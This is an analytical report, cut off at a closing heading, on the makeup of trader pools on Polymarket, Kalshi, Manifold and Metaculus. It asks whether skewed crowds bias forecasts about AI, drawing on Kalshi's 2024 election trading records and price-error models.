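# Who Trades on Real-Money and Play-Money Forecasting Sites, and Whether Their Views Bias Forecasts about AI

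## How each venue pays its forecasters and how a skewed crowd can move a price

A forecasting site gathers many people's judgements about a future event and publishes one probability. Some sites run a market, where traders buy and sell a contract that pays a fixed sum if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A contract that pays $1 and sells for 30 cents implies roughly a 30% chance. Other sites ask users for a probability, combine the answers, and score each user once the outcome is known. This report calls both kinds of site venues, and calls the people who trade or forecast on a venue its trader pool.

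The magazine Asterisk (2026), in a sceptical audit of the industry, recalls that in 2007 Kenneth Arrow, Daniel Kahneman and other scholars argued that prediction markets could improve public and private decisions. The industry is now mostly a betting business. About 90% of the money traded on Kalshi, which dominates the US market, goes on sport, and over 80% of Polymarket's goes on sport, cryptocurrency prices or elections. AI accounts for only a few dozen markets, with about $25 million in volume, on questions such as which laboratory will have the top model on a given date. People who want forecasts on longer-range questions, such as when AI will match human abilities, often turn to two smaller venues, Manifold and Metaculus, whose users play for a site currency or for reputation.

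None of these sites' users are a random sample of any population. Polymarket and Kalshi draw crypto users, sports bettors and professional traders. Manifold and Metaculus draw many people from the technology world and from the rationalist community, a loose movement that formed around blogs about reasoning and took an early interest in the risks of AI. The published forecasts may therefore reflect the politics of gamblers or the expectations of people who have spent years reading about AI. Whether they do depends on who participates, which each site's rules influence, and on how the site combines their opinions into a forecast.

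### The real-money markets: Polymarket and Kalshi

Polymarket has two separate markets. The international site runs on a blockchain and takes only cryptocurrency. The US exchange opened at the end of 2025, takes dollars and is regulated by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal derivatives agency, according to the Associated Press article *Polymarket is in a high-stakes race to win back trust* (2026). The US exchange lists far fewer contracts.

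Traders on the international site set the price among themselves through an order book, a running list of offers to buy and sell. If the highest bid for Yes is 34 cents and the lowest offer to sell is 40, Polymarket displays the midpoint, 37%, even though a buyer at that moment would pay 40 cents and a seller would get 34. When the gap exceeds 10 cents, the site shows the last traded price instead. New contracts are created when, for example, one person bids 60 cents for Yes and another bids 40 cents for No. Their combined dollar becomes one Yes token and one No token, and whoever is right collects the dollar. A buyer can therefore lose no more than the price paid, and every winner's gain comes from another trader's stake. The site doesn't limit the size of a trade, but a large order will move the price.

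Polymarket's fees give professional traders an advantage. The site charges the trader who accepts a standing offer (the taker) but not the one who posted it (the maker). The fee rate is 0.05 on tech contracts, 0.01 on economics and zero on geopolitics. Makers also receive a share of the fees their offers generate. A maker on the fourth tier, for example, receives $15 if its offers generate $100 in fees. A firm that quotes both sides of a contract all day can make money from these payments without having any opinion about the event.

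Joining Polymarket takes an email address, a Google account or a crypto wallet, according to its sign-up guide. A wallet is a blockchain account, and one person can hold several, which makes it hard for outsiders to count people. All trading uses pUSD, a token that Polymarket backs with USDC, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar. People who already hold crypto can place a bet in a few clicks, but newcomers have to learn a little about how it works or trust a system they don't understand, and many presumably don't bother.

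Polymarket also restricts trading by country. As of June 2026, its *Geographic Restrictions* listed the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Italy and Australia among the blocked countries. The Associated Press notes that Americans have regularly found ways around the ban. In some places, including Japan in June, the block applies to the website but not the programming interface, so people who can write a trading script still have access. Judging from the rules alone, one might guess that the Americans who still trade there are unusually comfortable with crypto and with breaking the terms of service.

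Reports conflict on whether the international site checks identity. On 27 May 2026, PYMNTS's *Polymarket Debuts New ID Verification Measures for Customers* relayed a report that the company had begun new checks. A day later, Miller (2026) reported in *Polymarket Clarifies No Identity Verification for Main Platform Amid Beta Testing* that the company denied this, saying the checks applied only to a test product and the main site would have none.

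Before anyone can trade on Kalshi, they must give their full name, date of birth, phone number and address, and sometimes a passport, driver's licence or Social Security number. Kalshi then checks watchlists for people under sanctions and "politically exposed persons" such as members of Congress. It limits each person to one account (*How do I open an account?*). These requirements deter people who want to bet anonymously, but users don't need to know anything about crypto.

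Kalshi's *Signing Up as an Individual* sets the minimum age at 18. Sportsbooks and casinos in most US states require customers to be 21, and the basketball league NBA and the golf organisation PGA Tour want the gap closed, according to Axios' *Kalshi announces steps to keep kids off prediction market* (2026). A 19-year-old who is too young for most sportsbooks can open a Kalshi account, bet on football and use the same balance to buy a contract on AI. Kalshi's contracts, like Polymarket's, pay $1 or nothing. The company's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, stresses that users trade with each other and never against a house. Readers usually take the midpoint between buyers' and sellers' prices as the implied probability.

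### The unpaid venues: Manifold and Metaculus

Manifold is a play-money market whose currency, mana, has little or no cash value, apart from what users could win during a trial of cash prizes. An ordinary account needs no deposit, crypto or passport. Users can write their own questions, which the real-money sites don't allow, according to Asterisk, so someone who wants a price on an obscure AI milestone can create a market for it. These features appeal to people who enjoy arguing about AI timelines, but people who trade for a living have no reason to join.

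Small questions rarely attract enough traders to fill an order book, so Manifold uses an automated market maker, a formula that traders can always trade against. In its simplest form, the market maker holds a pool of Y Yes shares and N No shares, keeps the product Y × N constant, and quotes a Yes price of N / (Y + N). A pool with 100 of each gives a price of 50%. A trader who spends 50 mana on Yes adds 50 shares of each kind to the pool and takes out Yes shares until the product is back at 10,000. The pool then holds 150 No and about 67 Yes, and the price is 69%. If the pool had started with 1,000 of each, the same 50 mana would have moved the price only to 52%. On a question with a small pool, one enthusiast can therefore move the price a long way, and someone else has to notice and care enough to move it back.

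The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin founded Metaculus, where users enter probabilities and gain or lose points instead of trading in a market. They can't lose money. Metaculus' *FAQ* gives the example of a five-day question that resolves Yes. A forecaster who said 80% throughout gains 70 points against a neutral baseline and 96 against fellow forecasters. One who said 20% from the second day on loses 68 points against the baseline and 106 against fellow forecasters. High scores earn medals each year, and some tournaments have cash prizes, which Metaculus divides according to how much and how accurately each person forecasted.

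Metaculus publishes a community prediction, which is the median of each person's latest forecast, with newer forecasts given more weight. It leaves bots out by default. It also hides the prediction for a while after a question opens, so that the first few forecasts don't anchor the rest.

Forecasting on Metaculus takes continued effort, because by default the site withdraws a forecast after a tenth of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster reaffirms it. On an AI question that stays open for twenty years, a forecaster has to return every two years to keep their forecast active. Casual visitors will therefore drop out of the aggregate forecast, leaving the most committed users. The choice of questions probably also affects who takes part. Metaculus lists AI among its main subjects, alongside science, technology, health, geopolitics and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work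 out how to do the most good and has AI as one of its chief concerns.

### The price-error formula

The clearest account of what a skewed pool does to a price comes from Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, who set out to test the complaint that young male gamblers can't forecast an election. In their model, trader i believes that the event has probability qᵢ and buys λᵢ(qᵢ − p) contracts at price p. The trader buys more the further the price sits below that belief, and sells if the price sits above it. The weight λᵢ reflects how much money the trader commits. Every purchase needs a matching sale, so the quantities must sum to zero, and this forces the price to equal the average belief weighted by money. Subtract the true probability t and what remains is the price error:

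B = Σ λᵢ(qᵢ − t) / Σ λᵢ

The formula does not include whether the traders resemble the public. A pool of only 25-year-old men prices an election correctly if their errors, weighted by their money, cancel out.

Composition can still get in, by way of beliefs. Give each trader a "type", a number that stands for politics or some other trait that might colour a forecast. The selection gap is the difference between the average type in the pool and the average type in a comparison population, here the electorate. One can measure it by counting heads or by counting dollars, and for a price the dollars matter. Then let ρ measure how strongly traders see the electorate in their own image, with ρ = 0 for someone whose forecast has nothing to do with their own politics. Crane and Strumpf show that, to a first approximation,

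price distortion ≈ ρ × (money-weighted selection gap) × (sensitivity of the win probability to the perceived electorate).

This is a product, so the distortion vanishes if either of the first two factors is zero. The price is not distorted if nine-tenths of the money is Republican but all the traders forecast from polls, or if the traders are wishful thinkers but equal money backs each side. Critics of an unrepresentative crowd have usually shown only that the headcount gap is large, without establishing ρ or the dollar-weighted gap. On Kalshi in 2024, the same paper found, the traders who supplied most of the volume showed no link between local politics and the side they took.

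The product rule belongs to one of the paper's four accounts of belief, in which traders misjudge an electorate, but a question about AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most cognitive work) has no electorate. A second account fits better. In it, a trader's forecast comes directly from the trader's type, and the pool's price differs from a representative crowd's forecast by an amount that depends on the covariance between taking part and holding the belief. If people who expect AGI soon are more likely to sign up, or bring more money, the price leans towards an early arrival.

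This second account measures bias against the average opinion of a representative crowd, which can itself be wrong about AI. A pool of software engineers might be far from public opinion and closer to the truth. An error that everybody shares, including the public, also distorts the price even when there is no selection gap. In Crane and Strumpf's model, a larger crowd with a common error settles more precisely on the wrong number. Metaculus likewise explains that individual biases tend to balance out unless the whole group has the same one.

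The weight given to each forecaster depends on the venue, so the same thousand people could produce three different forecasts. Polymarket and Kalshi weight views by the dollars behind them. Manifold weights them by mana, which accumulates with people who have traded well or who trade a lot. Metaculus counts everyone with a standing forecast once, adjusted for recency, so the gap in headcount between groups is close to the gap in their influence on the forecast.

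### Expressive trading and shared priors

A pool can lean in two ways that look alike from outside, and stakes work on only one of them.

The first is expressive trading, which means buying an outcome at any price because the trader favours it or wants to be seen backing it. If a trader thinks an outcome has a 40% chance but buys Yes at 52 cents out of loyalty, the expected loss is 12 cents a contract, which the trader could calculate beforehand. Some people accept that loss to show their support. But the loss grows with the size of the bet, so traders rarely bet large sums this way for long, and those who do it repeatedly end up with less to bet. The deterrent is weaker with mana, and on Metaculus forecasting this way leads to a worse score.

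The second is a shared prior, an expectation that most of the pool sincerely holds before looking at the question. A trader who puts the chance at 60% expects to make 8 cents on the same 52-cent contract. If the true chance is 40%, this trader loses 12 cents a contract on average, as much as the loyalist does. The trader gets no warning of this from the incentives. Higher stakes may make the problem worse, because a confident person with a lot of money has good reason to bet more of it.

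Evidence about elections is therefore only a limited guide to bias in AI forecasts. If traders don't bet their politics, that shows that stakes discourage them from trading to express a loyalty. But people who believe AI progress is about to speed up or stall don't see that belief as a loyalty. It is corrected only if questions resolve against it or better-informed opponents arrive with enough money to move the price. A question about AGI in the 2040s resolves very late, and betting on it ties up opponents' money for years. Contracts on human extinction also can't pay anyone who correctly bets that it will happen.

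Forecasts on resolved questions can be scored, usually with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting Yes as 1 and No as 0. Lower scores are better. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 52% scores 0.52² = 0.27 and a forecast of 28% scores 0.08. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens. Metaculus reports an average Brier score of 0.108 for its community prediction on questions that resolved in 2021. Scores from different venues can't be compared directly because one site may ask easier questions than another. For this reason, Asterisk could not rank the real-money markets against Manifold and Metaculus.

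A modest bias also takes many questions to detect. Suppose a venue prices a class of AI events at 52% and they happen 40% of the time. It takes about 70 independent questions for that gap of 12 percentage points to exceed two standard errors, the usual threshold for distinguishing bias from chance. AI questions often aren't independent, because the release of one strong new model can settle a dozen of them at once.

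### A worked example

Suppose two groups trade on whether an AI system will pass some test by the end of the year. Members of group A think that the chance is 60%, and members of group B think that it is 20%. Everyone has logarithmic utility, a standard assumption under which a given percentage gain is worth the same to rich and poor, so that people with the same belief stake the same fraction of their wealth. A trader with wealth w and belief q who buys x contracts at price p then maximises

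q ln(w + x(1 − p)) + (1 − q) ln(w − xp),

and setting the derivative to zero gives x = w(q − p) / (p(1 − p)). This has the same shape as the demand rule in the Crane and Strumpf model, with λ equal to w / (p(1 − p)). Since p is the same for everybody, the weights reduce to wealth, and the price is the wealth-weighted mean belief.

If A holds 80% of the wealth, the price is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52%. If A holds 20%, it is 28%. The opinions are the same in both cases, but the published probability is nearly twice as high when A has most of the money.

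In a pool where 80% of the people belong to group A, the median is 60% and group B has no effect on it. If B's members cut their forecast from 20% to 1%, the median stays at 60%, while the market price with A holding 80% of the wealth would drop from 52% to 48%. B starts to affect the median only when it approaches half of the (recency-weighted) crowd.

Suppose the two groups have a total wealth of 100, and the question resolves No after trading at 52%. Group A had staked a sixth of its 80 on Yes and loses about 13. Group B, whose estimate was much further from the price, had staked about 62% of its 20 on No and wins the 13 that A lost. A's share of the wealth falls from 80% to 67%, and the next question of the same kind opens at 47%, although nobody has changed their mind. A second No leaves the groups with equal wealth and lowers the price to 40%, and a third lowers it to 33%.

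Each No multiplies the ratio of A's wealth to B's by 0.4/0.8, or one half, and each Yes multiplies it by 0.6/0.2, or three. This is Bayes' rule, with each group's share of the wealth in place of the probability that the group is right. The market price can therefore reflect the evidence from past outcomes even if no trader changes their forecast.

The median doesn't give forecasters less weight after they have been wrong. After three misses, A's forecasters have worse scores but as many votes as before, so the median stays at 60% until they revise their views or leave. Metaculus used to calculate a second aggregate that weighted people by their record, but deprecated it in November 2024. On questions that resolved in 2021, it scored 0.107 against the community prediction's 0.108, so the gain from weighting was tiny, at least across all subjects combined.

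The example assumes that traders never adjust their beliefs after seeing the price, that there are no fees, and that every trader will stake the full amount the formula gives. Real traders do adjust their beliefs, and few would stake 62% of everything they own on an AI benchmark. If group B bet more cautiously, the price would stay closer to A's 60%, and B would win less from A if the question resolved No.

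The example also assumes that no new traders or money enter the pool, an assumption that probably matters most for AI. Losers on a real-money market can add money from their salaries. Whenever AI is in the news, new believers arrive with the same prior, and their money can build up group A's funds faster than wrong answers reduce them. The correction also happens only as questions resolve. Three No's take three weeks if questions resolve weekly, but if a question resolves in 2040, A keeps its 80% until then.

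## Kalshi's election traders in 2024

Through the autumn of 2024, prediction markets put Donald Trump's chance of winning the presidency 5 to 10 percentage points above the leading poll-based forecasts, and many commentators blamed the traders. According to an analysis on the financial site Benzinga, Polymarket's traders did not represent the electorate, because twice as many men as women hold cryptocurrency and men favoured Trump. The forecaster Nate Silver, then a paid adviser to Polymarket, wrote that its "crypto-adjacent user base has become more Trump-leaning". After Trump won, the campaign group Better Markets still objected that the bettors were "mostly young males" and could never be a valid sample of voters.

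Crane and Strumpf, who collected these complaints, had a record of who traded what on Kalshi, which the critics lacked. They concluded that the critics had described the traders correctly but were wrong about their effect on prices. The description of the traders is hard to dispute. The claim about prices also holds up fairly well for party politics, but the evidence for it is weaker than the headline figures suggest.

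### The trading records

Kalshi listed its first election contracts on 4 October 2024. The records run from that day to the election on 5 November and contain no names. Traders bought $338 million of contracts in that time, a third of it on election day and 63% in the last five days.

The researchers inferred traders' politics from where they lived, because nobody had asked the traders how they voted. They matched precinct results to zip codes by location to estimate how each zip code had split between Trump and Harris, then used Trump's share as the probability that a trader living there was a Republican. Someone from a place that voted 80–20 for Trump counts as 0.8 of a Republican and 0.2 of a Democrat. Averaging over about 190,000 traders with these weights gives an estimate of how Republicans and Democrats traded as groups.

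They also classified contracts by party. Buying Yes on Trump or No on Harris counted as Republican money, and they sorted contracts on states, Senate seats and control of Congress in the same way. The classification covered 395 markets and 93% of the dollars spent.

Finally, they split the traders into five groups by number of trades. A person who buys a contract out of loyalty will often do it once, while a person with thousands of trades is either watching the market all day or running a trading program. If loyalty drives trading, local politics should predict the side people take in every group, but if profit drives it, the link should fade as people trade more.

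### Young men with money from Democratic cities

The traders fit the critics' description in gender and age. Men made up 86% of them and supplied 97% of the volume. Just over half were under 30, compared with a fifth of eligible voters.

Where traders lived, by contrast, suggests a lean toward Harris. Traders clustered in New York, San Francisco, Chicago and northern Virginia. The average zip code voted 49.3% Republican when weighted by population, 44.8% when weighted by number of traders, and 27.7% when weighted by dollars traded. The selection gap is therefore 4.5 points by traders and nearly 22 by dollars. The gap by dollars is so much larger because the busiest 1% of zip codes supplied 77% of the volume. Almost a third of zip codes had no Kalshi traders, and those places voted 68% Republican.

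Judging by their sex, the traders leaned towards Trump, but judging by where they lived, they leaned heavily towards Harris. The lean by sex was smaller than the critics assumed, because although men voted for Trump by 55% to 43%, men under 30 split 49% to 48%. If all the traders had bet the way their sex and age group voted, about 53% of the money would have gone on Republicans. About 60% did, so young men backing their own candidate can't account for the market's lean.

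The concentration of trading among a few people is more extreme than anything described above. In the table below, the share of volume covers all election markets, and the share on Trump covers purchases of the two main presidential contracts.

| Trades made | Share of users | Share of volume | Money on Trump | Return per dollar traded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | 27% | −55.9% |
| 2 to 10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | 56% | −9.6% |
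| 11 to 100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | 59% | −9.5% |
| 101 to 5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | 68% | −1.6% |
| Over 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | 64% | +1.5% |

Users who made a single trade put 73% of their money on Harris. Some were presumably betting on the candidate they supported. Others may have liked the odds, since Harris contracts sold for around 40 cents and casual bettors are known to overpay for underdogs. The second explanation has some support, because the tilt appeared everywhere. Even in zip codes that voted more than 75% Republican, one-trade users put slightly less than half of their money on Republicans. They paid prices that implied they would win 44% of the time, but they won 27.5%.

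### How the link to local politics fades

To measure the link, Crane and Strumpf took the share S of each trader's money that went on Republican positions and estimated, within each group,

S = α + β × (Republican share of the local vote) + controls for sex and age,

counting traders in proportion to the dollars they spent. The coefficient β stands in for ρ, the strength with which traders' own politics colour their bets. It is 0.51 for one-trade users and 0.56 for those with two to ten trades. In other words, if one casual trader's zip code is 10 points more Republican than another's, that trader tends to put about 5 points more of their money on Republicans. For people with 11 to 100 trades β falls to 0.30. Above 100 trades it is 0.08, and the 95% confidence interval, from −0.03 to 0.24, includes zero.

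The range also includes some coefficients large enough to matter. The heavy traders' money came from places 22.6 points more Democratic than the country, so a coefficient of 0.08 would move about 2 points of that money towards Harris, and 0.24 would move about 5. Either shift would have made the market too pessimistic about Trump, whereas the complaint was that it was too optimistic about him.

The results by sex contradict the critics even more strongly. Among users who made one trade, men put 25% of their money on Republicans and women put 36%. Among those who made two to ten trades, men's share was also lower, by 5 points. In the groups that traded more, there was no reliable difference between men and women.

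The results for age are less clear. Among people with two to ten trades, those under 30 put 58% of their money on Republicans, against 43% for those aged 45 and over. The paper treats this as evidence against expressive trading, because voters under 30 were the most Democratic age group. But young people who bet on elections may not vote like other young people, and this is one figure consistent with many of the young traders being Trump supporters. Among people with more than 100 trades, the age gap is 9 points and not statistically distinguishable from zero.

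### The scores, and how much rests on one night

The accuracy comparison uses Brier scores, averaged over the days on which Kalshi's contracts traded. Lower is better.

| Forecaster | National race | Seven battleground states | 19 Senate races | 24 House districts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 0.166 | 0.167 | 0.090 | 0.229 (16 districts) |
| Kalshi | 0.185 | 0.182 | 0.090 | 0.241 |
| PredictIt | 0.219 | – | – | – |
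| Silver Bulletin (Nate Silver) | 0.241 | – | – | – |
| The Economist | 0.252 | 0.213 | 0.108 | – |
| FiveThirtyEight | 0.252 | 0.230 | 0.094 | 0.192 |

In each of the seven battleground states, Kalshi beat both models that covered those states. The authors also tested how a bettor would have done by buying one Kalshi contract on each day of the last month, always on the side that was underpriced according to FiveThirtyEight's probabilities. On the national race, that bettor would have lost 92 cents of every dollar.

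Kalshi's better score on the national race isn't decisive, because the race happened only once. Its price for Trump averaged about 57%, which scores 0.43², or roughly 0.185, given that he won. The models sat near 50% and scored about 0.25. If Harris had won, Kalshi would have scored about 0.33 and the models still about 0.25. The thirty days of forecasts amount to one test because they all depend on the same result. The state and Senate races add some evidence, but their results tend to move together, and Crane and Strumpf accept that calling them correctly was largely a repeat of the same success.

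Kalshi's forecasts were least accurate for the House. It opened contracts on 24 districts six days before the election, and they drew $236,000 in total, compared with $168 million for the two main presidential contracts. FiveThirtyEight's model was more accurate in 20 of the 24 districts, and someone who used it to bet against Kalshi's prices there would have earned a 58% return. The model also beat the market on which party would control the House, a contract that drew $424,000. The paper's explanation is that nobody spends much effort correcting a price when there is so little to win. It adds that six days and two dozen districts are too little data to rule out bad luck.

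### PredictIt's $850 limit

If large stakes keep traders' politics from affecting prices, politics should affect prices more on an exchange that forbids large stakes. PredictIt, a small research-oriented exchange, limits each trader to $850 per contract, so someone certain that a price is wrong can't do much to correct it. Crane and Strumpf had better information about traders in PredictIt's 2016 presidential market than about those on Kalshi. They knew each trader's party registration, where a record existed, and whether the trader had donated to a candidate.

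Registered Democrats put 36% of their shares on Trump, and registered Republicans put 58%, so members of both parties also bought many shares in the other party's candidate. The 22-point gap is large, but it comes from only 178 Democrats and 61 Republicans, who bought 22% of the shares. Most of the other traders had no party on record or belonged to a smaller one, and together they put 59% of their shares on Trump.

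The paper describes this gap as several times the size of Kalshi's. But the PredictIt figure uses actual party registration, while the Kalshi figure estimates party from zip codes, which blurs the difference between the parties. A fairer comparison uses only Kalshi users from places that voted overwhelmingly Republican or Democratic. Between those two groups, the gap in the share of money on Republicans was 31 points for users with one trade, 37 points for those with two to ten, and about zero for those with more than 100. PredictIt's 22-point gap is within that range. Its traders may have been no more partisan than ordinary Kalshi users, but nobody on the site had enough money to outweigh them.

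One odd result from PredictIt is that people who had donated to Clinton put a larger share on Trump than comparable traders did, by 31 points. The paper interprets this as insurance, with Clinton supporters buying contracts that would pay out if Trump won, and treats it as evidence against expressive trading. But trades made as insurance aren't forecasts, and they can also distort prices, because people who will pay extra for insurance push up the price of the outcome they fear.

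PredictIt's prices in 2024 fit the idea that the limit matters. Over the last month, its average for Trump was 53%, compared with about 50% in the models and 57% to 60% in the other markets. Ideology probably doesn't explain the difference. The economist David Rothschild had remarked in *How good are election prediction markets?* (2022) that the right dominated PredictIt's comment section, and that the limit kept some prices close to the average trader's view. If the commenters' politics had set the price in 2024, PredictIt should have been the most bullish market on Trump, but it was the least bullish.

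Other researchers disagree about how much of PredictIt's mispricing is political. Becker, McGurk and LoGrasso (2025), in *Partisan Sentiment and Returns From Online Political Betting Markets*, measured the partisan tone of posts on PredictIt's message boards for ten competitive states in 2020 and found that it may help to explain mispricing. Stershic and Gujral, in *Arbitrage in Political Prediction Markets*, found that PredictIt's contracts were chronically mispriced in 2016 compared with those of the Iowa Electronic Markets, and discuss its fee on profits and contract limits as causes. The two explanations are hard to separate, because fees and limits can leave a price wrong even if no trader is partisan, but can also keep other traders from correcting prices that partisans have moved.

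### Earlier lopsided crowds

Election markets have never had representative traders. The Iowa market of 1988 was open only to members of the University of Iowa. Its founders noticed that prices were accurate even though the average participant showed the usual biases. They proposed that a small number of active, unbiased traders set the price, an idea known as the marginal-trader hypothesis. Crane and Strumpf present the Kalshi data as the first direct confirmation of this hypothesis in a major election market. On Intrade, a later exchange, Rothschild and the economist Rajiv Sethi found a crowd that was "predominantly young and male", and prices that leaned towards the views of the traders with the most money rather than those who knew the most.

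New York had a large open market in election bets from the 1880s, and newspapers printed the names of the bettors. *Inside the Markets Aggregating Political Reality* traced 80 people who bet on the 1900 election through that year's census. All were men, 44% were bankers or brokers (compared with 0.6% of the city's men), and their median age was 41. This crowd skewed old, whereas Kalshi's skewed young. Between 1884 and 1940 the New York markets picked the winner of every presidential election but one, though the paper reports that they became less accurate and less popular once polling arrived.

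These cases show that a narrow crowd can produce good prices, but not why, because no record survives of how the New York bettors' politics related to their bets. The 80 names are also those that reporters chose to print, so the rich and well connected are presumably overrepresented.

### Objections to the inference

Critics in 2024 were mostly talking about Polymarket, but the records come from Kalshi, and nobody has comparable ones for Polymarket. Polymarket's price for Trump averaged 2.4 points higher than Kalshi's, while one trader there built a very large position on him. The missing records matter more if other markets influenced Kalshi's price, as they may have. *Price Discovery Across Political Prediction Markets* (Aktuğ and Torul, 2026) compared nine betting venues during the 2024 campaign, using a standard method from stock-market research to estimate how much each venue contributed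 to movements in a shared price. Polymarket and the British exchange Betfair together accounted for nearly 85%.

Crane and Strumpf concede that their data cover only one exchange and can't show whether Kalshi's traders worked out a price themselves or copied it from elsewhere. They argue that this doesn't affect their question, because someone who keeps Kalshi's price in line with Polymarket's is still trading for profit. That is true for Kalshi. But if Polymarket's traders had pushed its price up for political reasons, profit-seekers on Kalshi would have brought the same error into Kalshi's price, and Kalshi's records would show no more sign of political trading than they do now.

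Two-sided traders, who hold positions on both sides of a contract, supplied about four-fifths of the volume among people with more than 100 trades, and the direction of their trading was unrelated to local politics. That would be expected whatever their views, since quoting both sides takes no opinion. Under the paper's demand rule, a trader who ends up with equal holdings on both sides looks the same as one who agrees with the price, whether the price is 57% or 52%. The neutrality of two-sided traders therefore doesn't show whose judgment produced the 57% price.

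In practice the group wasn't so neutral. A trader counts as two-sided in the paper if at least 10% of their money on the main contracts is on their smaller side, so someone with 90% on Trump would qualify. About 65% of the group's purchases were bets on Republicans. Some of these traders evidently did have an opinion, and it was unrelated to how their neighbours voted.

Heavy traders who bet mainly on one side are the better test, and among them the link between politics and bets remained. The gap between Republicans and Democrats was 4.8 points using the fractional method and about 20 points between the strongholds, compared with 8 and 33 points for one-sided traders with 11 to 100 trades. So the link weakens with activity even among people who are betting on the result, though much less than the headline comparison implies. The one-sided heavy traders won 60% of the time at prices that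 implied 51%, but they had mostly bought the side that won, so we can't tell from one election whether this was skill or luck.

The paper's explanation is that people who scale up their trading tend to stop betting on the outcome and start trading on price changes, and that they make this switch for profit. This is a reasonable explanation of why trading volume stops reflecting traders' politics, but it doesn't explain how the people who took a side arrived at their probabilities.

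Traders with more than 100 trades account for 93% of gross volume, but gross volume counts the same dollar again each time its owner trades it. If one counts only purchases of party-aligned contracts, the paper's own figures add up to a 37% share for people with 100 trades or fewer, and 45% on the two main presidential contracts, compared with their 7% of gross volume. When the authors pool all traders, compare people of similar activity and weight them by dollars, the coefficient on local politics is 0.31, well above zero.

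A different calculation still supports the conclusion. Reweighting the zip codes with at least 20 traders so that each counted in proportion to its population raised the Republican share of the money from 58.5% to 60.2%. Regardless of which party the casual traders favored, the unusual geographic distribution of Kalshi's users lowered the Republican share by only 1.7 percentage points.

All of this relies on addresses as a guide to politics, but heavy traders may not resemble their neighbours. A Manhattan options trader, for example, isn't a random draw from Manhattan. If most heavy traders supported Trump in Democratic and Republican areas alike, local votes wouldn't predict their bets, and the whole group could still lean towards him. Crane and Strumpf respond with the party registrations of PredictIt traders. In both Republican and Democratic areas, the local vote was within about six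 points of the share of traders registered as Republicans. This suggests that addresses are a reasonable guide to the politics of people who trade on politics in general, but it doesn't directly cover the 0.2% of Kalshi users who did most of the trading.

Kalshi supplied the data and has an obvious interest in the findings, since its business depends partly on persuading regulators and newsrooms that its prices are informative. The authors take responsibility for any errors, and they report results unfavorable to the exchange, including those on House districts and one-sided traders. Anyone repeating the analysis would still need Kalshi's cooperation.

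### Evidence from other elections

The most useful evidence beyond a single outcome comes from returns over many elections. If partisans habitually overpaid for one side, buying that side every time would lose money. *Are Prediction Markets Politically Biased?* (Zitzewitz, 2026) examined returns on election bets between 1880 and 2025 and found no sign that the markets overpriced candidates of either the left or the right. It also found no overpricing linked to candidates' demographic characteristics in recent elections. The data don't identify the traders, so they can't show whether prices were fair because the crowd was politically balanced or because an unbalanced crowd kept its politics out of its bets. The Kalshi records complement the paper by providing evidence on that question.

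But an average over 145 years can hide errors that cancel out, and some were glaring. In *Prediction Markets Have an Elections Problem*, Johnson recalls that people could still make money by betting on Joe Biden weeks after it was clear that Trump had lost in 2020. Either some traders sincerely believed that the result would change, or they were paying to say so. For a while, the traders betting on Biden didn't have enough money, or enough reason to tie it up, to fully correct the price.

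Two studies are more critical of the 2024 markets. Sebastian Saiegh compared ways of forecasting the result and found that prediction markets were too volatile and prone to overestimation, but that neither unrepresentative traders nor partisan bias explained these faults. Clinton and Huang's *Prediction Markets?* covered more than 2,500 political markets on Iowa, Kalshi, PredictIt and Polymarket, and it challenges the view that such markets necessarily process information well. A passage from the study, quoted in Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets*, suggests that traders may overreact to news and then correct themselves, making prices swing back and forth. Such swings can occur without a bias towards either party.

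In the 2026 midterms, by contrast, Kalshi's traders favored Democrats, giving them a 92% chance of winning the House and 69% for the Senate two days before the vote, according to Croucher (2026) in *Midterm polls, prediction markets ride "blue wave" to death or glory*. Traders who always bet on Republicans would be unlikely to have produced those prices. Yglesias (2026) noted in *Is the blue wave forecast by polling real?* that in September the markets had given Democrats perhaps slightly lower odds than Nate Silver's model. That might reflect a small Republican lean, or traders might have remembered that the models underrated Trump in 2024.

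Their accuracy in 2026 was less impressive than in 2024. Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) quotes a New York Times analysis that found the markets did no better than poll-based forecasts for most of the campaign and pulled ahead only near the end, as the polls became outdated. Kalshi and Polymarket both announced that their favourites had won 98% of races, a figure that appears in the R Street Institute's *Prediction Markets Show America Needs More Election Competition* (2026). Most American races aren't close, so picking most winners is easy. Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report of big surprises in Brazil, Serbia and Wisconsin, but surprises are evidence of political bias only if they consistently favour the same political side.

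### Why party loyalty is a poor guide to expectations about AI

The Kalshi result is decent evidence that traders with real money at stake mostly don't bet according to party loyalty. The same method can't show whether traders' worldviews influence their bets on AI.

Crane and Strumpf could detect partisanship because it varied among the traders and because they had voting data by zip code. There are no such data on when people expect AI to match human abilities. If most traders share the same expectation, there is also little variation to detect, so a regression like theirs would return a coefficient near zero even though the price could still be well off.

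Election traders can also check their views against polls, which sample the voters who will decide the result. Several political scientists told Croucher that market odds largely reflect the polls. A professional with no interest in politics can notice when a price has drifted from the polls and make money from the difference. Surveys of AI experts instead collect opinions about what will happen, much like the opinions traders already hold.

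Kalshi also has a good record on economic data. Research cited by Crane and Strumpf found that economists who lean Republican forecast higher growth when a Republican is president, and forecast it less accurately. But Kalshi's markets on inflation and unemployment do at least as well as the consensus of professional forecasters. Those figures come out on a regular schedule, after a long history of earlier releases, so a trader with a slanted view of the economy soon loses money. Few questions about AI have such a regular schedule and long history.

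The AI markets that Asterisk counted also had less trading volume than the presidential contracts, where the markets did best. They averaged, very roughly, a million dollars each at most, which is closer to the volume of Kalshi's contract on control of the House, where a poll-based model beat the market. Two-sided traders may also trade AI contracts. If they do, they will narrow the gap between the buying and selling prices, but the midpoint will still depend on the traders who came with a view on the outcome.

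## Polymarket's crypto traders and large accounts

On Polymarket's international site, anyone can look up every trade an account has made, but not the name, age or country of the person behind it. Nobody has records of Polymarket's users like the ones Kalshi gave Crane and Strumpf, so researchers have learned a lot about how Polymarket's traders behave but very little about who they are.

### What the blockchain records

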